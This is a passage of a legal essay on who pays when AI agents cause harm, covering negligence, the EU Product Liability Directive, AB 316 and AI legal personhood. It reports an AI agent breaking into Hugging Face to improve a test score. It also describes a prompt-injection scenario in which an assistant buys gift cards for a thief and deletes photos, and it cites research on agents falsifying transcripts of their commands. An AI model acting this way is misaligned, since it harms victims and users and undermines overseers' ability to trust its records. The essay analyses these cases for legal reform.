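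If a junior tester hacks another company to improve a test result, the tester's employer may have to pay no matter how carefully it trained and supervised its staff, as long as the hacking was closely enough connected with the job. If an AI agent does the same, the victim has to prove that the company using the agent was careless. A company can therefore lower its legal risk by replacing the tester with software, which Ayres and Balkin want to prevent.

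English law fills part of the gap with non-delegable duties, which a person still owes after giving the work to someone else. A hospital owes its patients safe treatment, and an employer owes its staff a safe system of work. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce concludes that whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm, even if it was reasonable to use the AI. But these duties protect only patients, employees and a few other groups. A company like Hugging Face probably has no comparable relationship with the company whose agents attack it.

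A legislature could close the rest of the gap by making deployers strictly liable. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, compares AI systems with farm animals, whose owner commonly has to pay for the damage they do, whatever the owner intended. A court would then never have to examine an AI agent's intentions. For Hugging Face, this gives a quick and fair answer, since OpenAI made the agents, ran them and stood to benefit. It is less fair to a small hotel that rents a voice AI, because the hotel cannot make the AI safer in the way a farmer can choose a better fence.

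### Product liability

Product liability already does not require proof of fault, and the EU has extended it to software. Under the *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024), a claimant has to prove that a product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. One of the directive's introductory paragraphs says that a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

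The manufacturer still has a defence if it can prove that even the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. An AI company may try to use this defence, since researchers can't fully explain how its models reach their outputs. The argument should usually fail for AI agents, because their general weakness is well known even if nobody foresaw the particular accident.

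The directive is the most generous liability rule for software, but it doesn't cover most of the harm that AI agents do in transactions. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. Pure financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves. Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company. Geoffrey Fowler could not claim for his $31 eggs, nor could the hotel guest if she lost money on a wrong promise.

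According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the directive applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026, and by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing it into national law. English law is narrower still. Whittaker reports that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably covers AI only when it is part of a physical product such as a robot. The Law Commission plans to review this.

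### Indemnities

Companies in a supply chain can also decide by contract who pays. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss, such as a vendor's promise to reimburse a hotel for claims over what its voice AI tells guests. Whittaker describes contract as the main way to divide AI risk in a supply chain, and the taskforce sees no special difficulty in applying it to AI.

An indemnity settles who finally bears a loss but doesn't reduce what the victim can claim. The guest can still sue the hotel, which then asks the vendor for the money. The hotel can recover only what the indemnity's wording allows and the vendor can pay. Suppose a vendor charges the hotel $12,000 a year and limits its indemnity to one year's fees. If a faulty update makes the AI give away $100,000 of rooms, the hotel bears $88,000 of the loss. The vendor may be unable to recover even its $12,000 from the model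 maker, since model makers' terms often pass liability to their customers.

Where the EU directive applies, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or reduce its liability to the injured person. But a small software company can get a manufacturer that uses its software to promise not to seek reimbursement from it for any compensation the manufacturer pays.

### What does California's AB 316 forbid?

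Since January 1, 2026, California defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". AB 316 added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46.

The same section leaves them other defences:

- They can present evidence about causation, for example that the harm would have happened without the AI.
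- They can present evidence about foreseeability.
- They can argue that another person or company was partly at fault.
- They can raise any other affirmative defence, such as the claimant's having sued too late.

The prohibition, which the law firm Baker Botts calls "narrow but targeted", may be narrower than it looks. A company can't tell a jury that its agent acted on its own, but it can use much of the same evidence to argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the agent did. According to the California Legislature's analysis, senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences remained, so they left this one available deliberately.

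Without those defences, though, AB 316 would have come close to imposing strict liability on everyone involved with an AI system, including the small hotel. As it stands, it bars defendants from arguing that the machine alone was responsible, so the court has to examine what they did. It also stops the user, the vendor and the model maker from all blaming software that nobody can sue.

### An agent that obeys a stranger

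Sometimes an AI agent does something its user didn't ask for because a criminal wanted it done. Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to compare hotels, and one of the web pages it reads contains hidden instructions, like those in Brave's demonstration against Comet. The assistant follows them, buys $600 of gift cards with her saved card, sends the codes to a thief and deletes a folder of family photos.

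The thief is the easiest person to classify. For those few minutes, the assistant was the thief's instrument, and the thief had all the intent a fraud statute could require. But the thief has probably vanished. The woman's bank may have to refund the payment, but it is unclear who should bear any loss the bank doesn't cover.

According to Whittaker, the taskforce would rarely hold a developer or deployer responsible when a wrongdoer misuses its AI, except where the danger was obvious. That rule fits a case where a swindler uses a chatbot to write a letter. It fits this case less well, because the woman wasn't misusing anything and the product's fault was that it followed a stranger's instructions. The developer or deployer may well be responsible for that fault, as a locksmith may be for a lock that opens for anyone who asks.

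The vendor looks like the best defendant. Hidden instructions are a known danger, and the vendor decided that the assistant could read unknown pages and spend money in the same session. It could have required the user's approval for gift cards, which thieves like because they are hard to trace. The model maker could have made the model more resistant to hidden instructions, but it didn't choose to connect the model to a payment card. The user's own conduct matters too. Mishcon de Reya gives the example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing it is dangerous, and whose damages a court would probably reduce. A user who had switched off purchase approvals against the vendor's advice would be in a similar position.

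| | User | Vendor | Model maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could it have done? | Kept purchase approvals on | Required approval, or kept reading and paying apart | Made the model harder to manipulate and warned vendors |
| Negligence claim for the $600 | May lose part of her damages | Likeliest to pay, if the court allows claims for financial loss | Probably pays only if it ignored or hid a serious weakness |
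| EU directive: the $600 | No compensation | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |
| EU directive: the photos | Compensation may shrink if she ignored security updates | Liable if the assistant was defective | Also liable if the model was the defective part |

Oddly, the directive treats the money and the photos differently. She can't claim the $600, because it is pure financial loss, but if she pays a specialist $600 to recover the photos, she can claim that cost unless she had a backup that would have restored them for free. But the directive is stricter on the manufacturer than English negligence is when a thief is involved. If a security weakness made the assistant defective, the thief's part in the damage doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes her.

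California's AB 316 would stop the vendor from blaming the assistant but would let it blame the thief, the model maker or the woman. The vendor and the model maker might each say that the other's safeguard failed. Under English law, when several parties have each broken a duty and no single breach was necessary or sufficient to cause the harm, the claimant may only have to show that each breach "materially contributed to the damage". Mishcon de Reya reports that the taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts couldn't apply that approach to AI.

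### What records would a court need?

None of these rules helps a claimant who can't show what happened. In the gift card case, a court would need to know which assistant made the purchase, which model version it used, what the woman had allowed it to do, what it read before it bought the cards, and whether anyone approved the order. If the records contained only the order, the court couldn't tell the theft from a purchase she regrets.

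Several proposals address parts of this problem. Blycha and colleagues propose a public registry of AI agents, which would help a claimant find out who is behind an agent. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a user signs a digital record of what the agent may buy, which can include a price limit. The signature reveals any later change to the record. If the woman's record covered only hotel rooms, the gift cards would plainly be outside it. But the record can't show why an agent exceeded its permission, so a court would also need a log of what the agent read and did.

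The EU directive gives manufacturers a reason to keep such logs and hand them over. A court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, or if the product lacks logging that the law requires. The manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption. The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for systems it classes as high-risk, but a shopping assistant isn't normally one of them, so the missing-log presumption may not help the people in this example.

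The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that AI companies systematically log cases of agent misbehaviour in their internal tests and investigate the worst ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. California's experience suggests that voluntary disclosure won't be enough. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a formal demand for information in September. According to Smalley, Bonta now alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and other selected material. One customer with a $600 claim has little chance of getting information that a state with subpoena powers struggles to obtain.

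Records can also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made it look as if they had run a different command. These were small tests and easy to notice, and Greenblatt adds that the investigators saw no agent successfully alter the transcripts' original source. Still, a log is weak evidence if the agent it describes can write to it. Vendors should keep it where the agent can't reach it, and preferably where their own staff can't quietly edit it either.

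Better logs would increase a vendor's risk of eavesdropping claims, because they would hold the words of people who never agreed to have them kept. The vendor therefore has good reason to delete each call as soon as it ends, but doing so destroys the best evidence of what its AI promised. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the instructions, approvals and actions for as long as someone could sue over them, store the full conversation only briefly, and forbid the vendor from using either except to settle disputes.

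## Should an AI system ever be a party in its own right?

Anyone who loses money because of an AI agent has to find a person or an organisation to sue, and sometimes there is nobody suitable. The thief who hid instructions on a web page may have vanished, or the company that used the agent may have taken reasonable care. Some writers would solve this problem by making the AI system a legal person, which could make contracts, hold money and pay damages. Companies already have this status although nobody thinks they have feelings, so the proposal doesn't depend on whether AI systems have any.

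### An AI as trustee

Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, asks whether an AI system could serve as a trustee. A trustee owns property for someone else's benefit, for example by investing money that a woman left to her grandchildren and paying them the income. Solum imagines software taking over this job in three stages:

1. A human trustee makes the investment decisions, while a program places the orders, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return.
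2. The program becomes a better investor than people are, so those who set up trusts tell the human to follow its advice. One human can now look after thousands of trusts and does little except sign documents.
3. Someone setting up a trust leaves the human out, to save the fee and to avoid the risk that a human trustee will steal the money or overrule the program and lose it.

Legal status matters only at the third stage. The trustee has to own the trust's property, and a program can't own anything.

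One of the two main objections Solum considers is that a trustee needs judgment. Suppose the trust's terms require investment in Imperial Russian bonds, and then a revolution makes them worthless. Solum imagined a program buying more of them at low prices, and thought in 1992 that software was a long way from handling such surprises. This objection is much weaker now, since an ordinary AI model can recognise from the news that the instruction no longer makes sense.

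The other objection is that software can't take responsibility. A trustee who invests carelessly has to compensate the beneficiaries, and one who steals can go to prison. Solum answered that an AI trustee could buy insurance against carelessness, perhaps more cheaply than a human could. Insurers may refuse to cover deliberate wrongs, but Solum thought the program in this example would be incapable of stealing, so nobody would need to deter it. The break-in at Hugging Face makes that hard to assume of today's AI agents. Solum acknowledged in a footnote that a more intelligent program might commit a crime on its own initiative, such as trading on inside information it got from other AIs.

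The trustee example also has an easier solution. As Solum notes, companies can already be trustees, so a trust company could own the property and leave all the work to an AI system. The beneficiaries could then sue the company. They would pay something for that protection, but an AI trustee would have to pay for insurance too.

### What could the law copy from companies?

The company is the best precedent for a legal person that isn't human, and it shows that such a person can depend on others to act for it. Chopra and White distinguish independent legal persons, such as adults, who can act alone, from dependent ones, who act through somebody else, as a small child does through a guardian. An AI system with dependent status could own money and owe debts while a human dealt with its lawsuits. This is more realistic than full independence, but it still requires the human whom Solum's third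 stage was meant to remove.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. According to the Law Commission, experts in AI and other fields replied in an open letter that legal personality for robots would be ethically and legally inappropriate, and the idea has gone no further.

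The American law professor Shawn Bayern argues that existing company law may already allow a program to control a legal person that nobody owns. Someone forms a limited liability company, agrees in its founding documents that it will do whatever the program decides, gives it some money, and then withdraws as its only member. This works only if the company survives without members, which is far from certain, because many American statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, and a judge may doubt that legislators meant to allow such an arrangement. The founder could instead remain the owner and still let AI run nearly everything, but the company would then be the party to its contracts, and the AI would still be its instrument.

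The guest who booked a hotel room through her assistant does not need the hotel's voice AI to be a legal person, because she already has a claim against the hotel. If the voice AI were the other party to the contract, she would have booked with software that has no rooms to provide. It would make more sense to treat the voice AI as the hotel's legal agent. As a legal person, it could agree to act for the hotel and guarantee that it had authority, and if the hotel rejected the booking, she could claim against the AI's own money.

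### A $2 million loss and a $50,000 fund

Suppose an AI purchasing agent is a legal person with $50,000 of its own. It sends faulty instructions to a factory it has no contract with, and the factory loses $2 million. If only the agent is liable, the factory recovers $50,000 and bears the other $1.95 million.

The strongest objection to legal status for AI is that companies could use AI systems as "liability shields", as the Law Commission warns. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) cites a similar warning by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant that powerful people could exploit the status. The Law Commission also mentions, as a possible advantage, that separating developers from liability might encourage innovation. This is the same effect as the liability shield, because the developer avoids paying compensation that the injured person would otherwise receive.

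The shield also makes accidents more likely. Suppose the company behind the agent could spend $100,000 on a safeguard that removes a 10% chance of the $2 million loss. If the company is liable, the risk costs it $200,000 on average, so the safeguard is worth buying. If it can lose only the agent's $50,000, the risk costs it $5,000 on average, so it saves money by skipping the safeguard.

The International Tin Council is a precedent for a legal person that runs out of money. In the 1980s a group of states traded tin through the council, which had its own legal personality. The price collapsed and the council couldn't pay its debts. Its creditors tried to sue the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that the debts were the council's alone.

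A defender of AI personhood can fairly reply that companies already limit liability in this way. If someone starts a company with $50,000 and it ends up owing $2 million, the owner usually doesn't have to pay the difference. But people run companies, and an employee or director who personally injures someone through carelessness can often be sued as well. English law also requires companies to name their directors and file accounts. When an AI agent causes harm, there may be no careless person to sue. Agents are also easier to create in large numbers. A business could divide its work among 40 agents with $50,000 each and truthfully advertise $2 million in funds, but the victim of any one agent could recover only $50,000.

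The objection is weaker for people who choose to deal with the agent. A supplier can check the fund and refuse an order for more than $50,000, or ask the company behind the agent for a guarantee. The factory had no such choice, and neither did Hugging Face. If legislators ever experiment with giving agents legal status, they should therefore limit it to contracts between businesses and leave the people behind the agent liable to everyone else.

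### Would compulsory insurance close the gap?

A legislature could require every agent to carry insurance, as most countries do for cars. The table shows what the factory would receive if it won its case and the insurer accepted the claim.

| Who is liable? | Money available | Factory receives | Factory bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only | $50,000 fund | $50,000 | $1,950,000 |
| Agent only, with $1 million of insurance | $1,050,000 | $1,050,000 | $950,000 |
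| Agent only, with $2 million of insurance | $2,050,000 | $2,000,000 | Nothing |
| Deployer, a small business without insurance | $300,000 | $300,000 | $1,700,000 |
| Deployer, with $2 million of insurance | $2,300,000 | $2,000,000 | Nothing |

Enough insurance closes the gap whether the agent or the deployer is liable. A car doesn't have to be a legal person for its owner to insure it. The fourth row also shows that the present law doesn't guarantee payment, because many deployers are small. This is a good argument for compulsory insurance but not for personhood.

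Insurance for AI agents would also have gaps. The problem Solum raises about deliberate wrongs could become serious if courts presumed that an agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions, as Ayres and Balkin suggest. The insurer could then call an accident deliberate and refuse to pay, unless the statute prevented this. Insurers can cover car accidents because most drivers don't crash on the same day, but many AI agents run on the same model, so a faulty update could make 1,000 of them fail together. If each caused a $2 million loss, the insurers would owe $2 billion at once.

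### Could an AI have duties without being a person?

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues propose a position between treating AI agents as tools and making them persons. The law would place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. An agent would serve its user but refuse to do things that would be illegal for a human in its place. If the hotel told its voice AI to claim falsely that only one room was left, the AI would have to refuse.

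In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) gives a practical reason to think this way. A founder has AI agents research a market, design a product and write a pitch to investors. One agent may break a website's terms while collecting data, another may copy a patented design, and the third may mislead the investors. Whatever a court calls these agents, their behaviour either complies with the law or violates it, so Kolt describes them as subjects of law in practice.

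Solum mentions an old precedent for giving duties to something without much legal personality. A court hearing a shipping case can treat the ship itself as the defendant and find it "guilty". Solum also discusses John Chipman Gray, an early 20th-century legal scholar who wondered what the point was of giving duties to a thing that can't understand the law or act on it. Gray's question is easier to answer for an AI agent than for a ship, because an AI model can read a statute and change what it does as a result. But a ship is valuable and a claimant can have it sold, while a copy of an AI agent is worth almost nothing to them because the vendor can make another.

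A court therefore couldn't enforce these duties against the agent in the usual ways. It has no money for a fine, and prison is meaningless for software. A court could order someone to switch the agent off or retrain it, but the order would go to a company, which would also bear the cost. Acting in advance is more promising. O'Keefe and colleagues are most concerned with high-stakes uses such as government work, where a legislature could forbid officials to use an agent until someone had tested whether it refuses illegal instructions.

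Giving AI agents legal duties could also help victims. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks an employer can't be vicariously liable for an AI agent because no other legal person has committed a wrong. A statute that gave agents duties could treat a breach as the required wrong and make the deployer pay for it. The deployer would then be liable even if it hadn't been careless, but only if the agent did something that would be unlawful for a human. That is narrower than strict liability for all harm an agent causes, and it would stop companies from lowering their legal risk by replacing staff with software.

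The law is often unclear. While the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity was on appeal, a law-following agent asked to buy toilet paper on Amazon would have had to predict the outcome. An agent that refused whenever it was unsure would be useless for many ordinary tasks. An agent's legal duties would work better if they covered only clear and serious rules, such as those against fraud and breaking into computers.

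### What have lawmakers decided?

The Law Commission calls legal personality for AI a "perhaps radical" option and makes no recommendation. In its 2025 paper, it doubts that any current system is advanced enough to warrant the status, but expects the option to get more attention as the technology improves. It also lists what a legislature would have to decide first:

- Which systems would qualify? A spam filter probably shouldn't, but an AI agent might. Theorists have suggested autonomy, awareness and intentionality as tests.
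- Would each system need a human or corporate owner, as a company has shareholders, and would the owner's liability be limited?
- How would people identify the system, and how could a court punish it?
- What standard of care would it owe? An AI system may be better than a human professional at some parts of a job and worse at others.

The last question would remain even if the others were answered, because making an AI system a legal person doesn't determine when it has done something wrong.

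Several American states have gone in the opposite direction, often for reasons that had little to do with AI. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, under which AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Liebman reports that the law's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, said the farming industry had raised the issue because it was worried about animal rights. Her first draft covered all animals and inanimate objects, which arguably included humans and companies, so she replaced it with a version that protects both. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that bars government bodies, including courts, from recognising AI as a legal person. Its sponsor was mainly concerned about environmentalists who wanted legal personhood for nature.

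North Dakota's legislators removed a ban of this kind from their 2023 law and kept only a general definition of "person", Liebman explains, although the law sometimes appears on lists of such bans. Tennessee also chose a definition. An April 2026 law excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. The reasons given in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) include robots appointed as chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office.

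The newer bills are more concerned with liability. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and its sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", as reported in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) describes a similar aim behind an Ohio bill. But no American court treats AI as a person that could be held liable, so these bills guard against a future change in the law more than a defence companies can use now. California's AB 316 addresses the problem more directly by limiting what defendants can argue.

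Tony Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review, objects that such laws close the question permanently, and suggests that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. "Permanently" is too strong, because a legislature can repeal its own statutes. An expiry date would at least force a new debate, although companies might use that debate to lobby for a liability shield.

These laws might also affect the proposal for duties without personhood. Liebman describes two theories of legal personhood. Under the orthodox theory, anything with legal rights or duties is a legal person, so placing even one duty on an AI agent might violate Idaho's ban. Under the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of many rights and duties, so a single duty probably wouldn't make an agent a person. A state that wants law-following agents should therefore say in its statute that the duties don't make them persons.

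The bans also don't clearly prevent Bayern's arrangement, in which the legal person is a company and the AI only makes its decisions. Missouri's Senate Bill 859 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's officer, director or manager, according to Didonna (2026) in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*. A founder could still appoint a human director who approves whatever the AI proposes, but an injured person would then have someone to sue if that director was careless.
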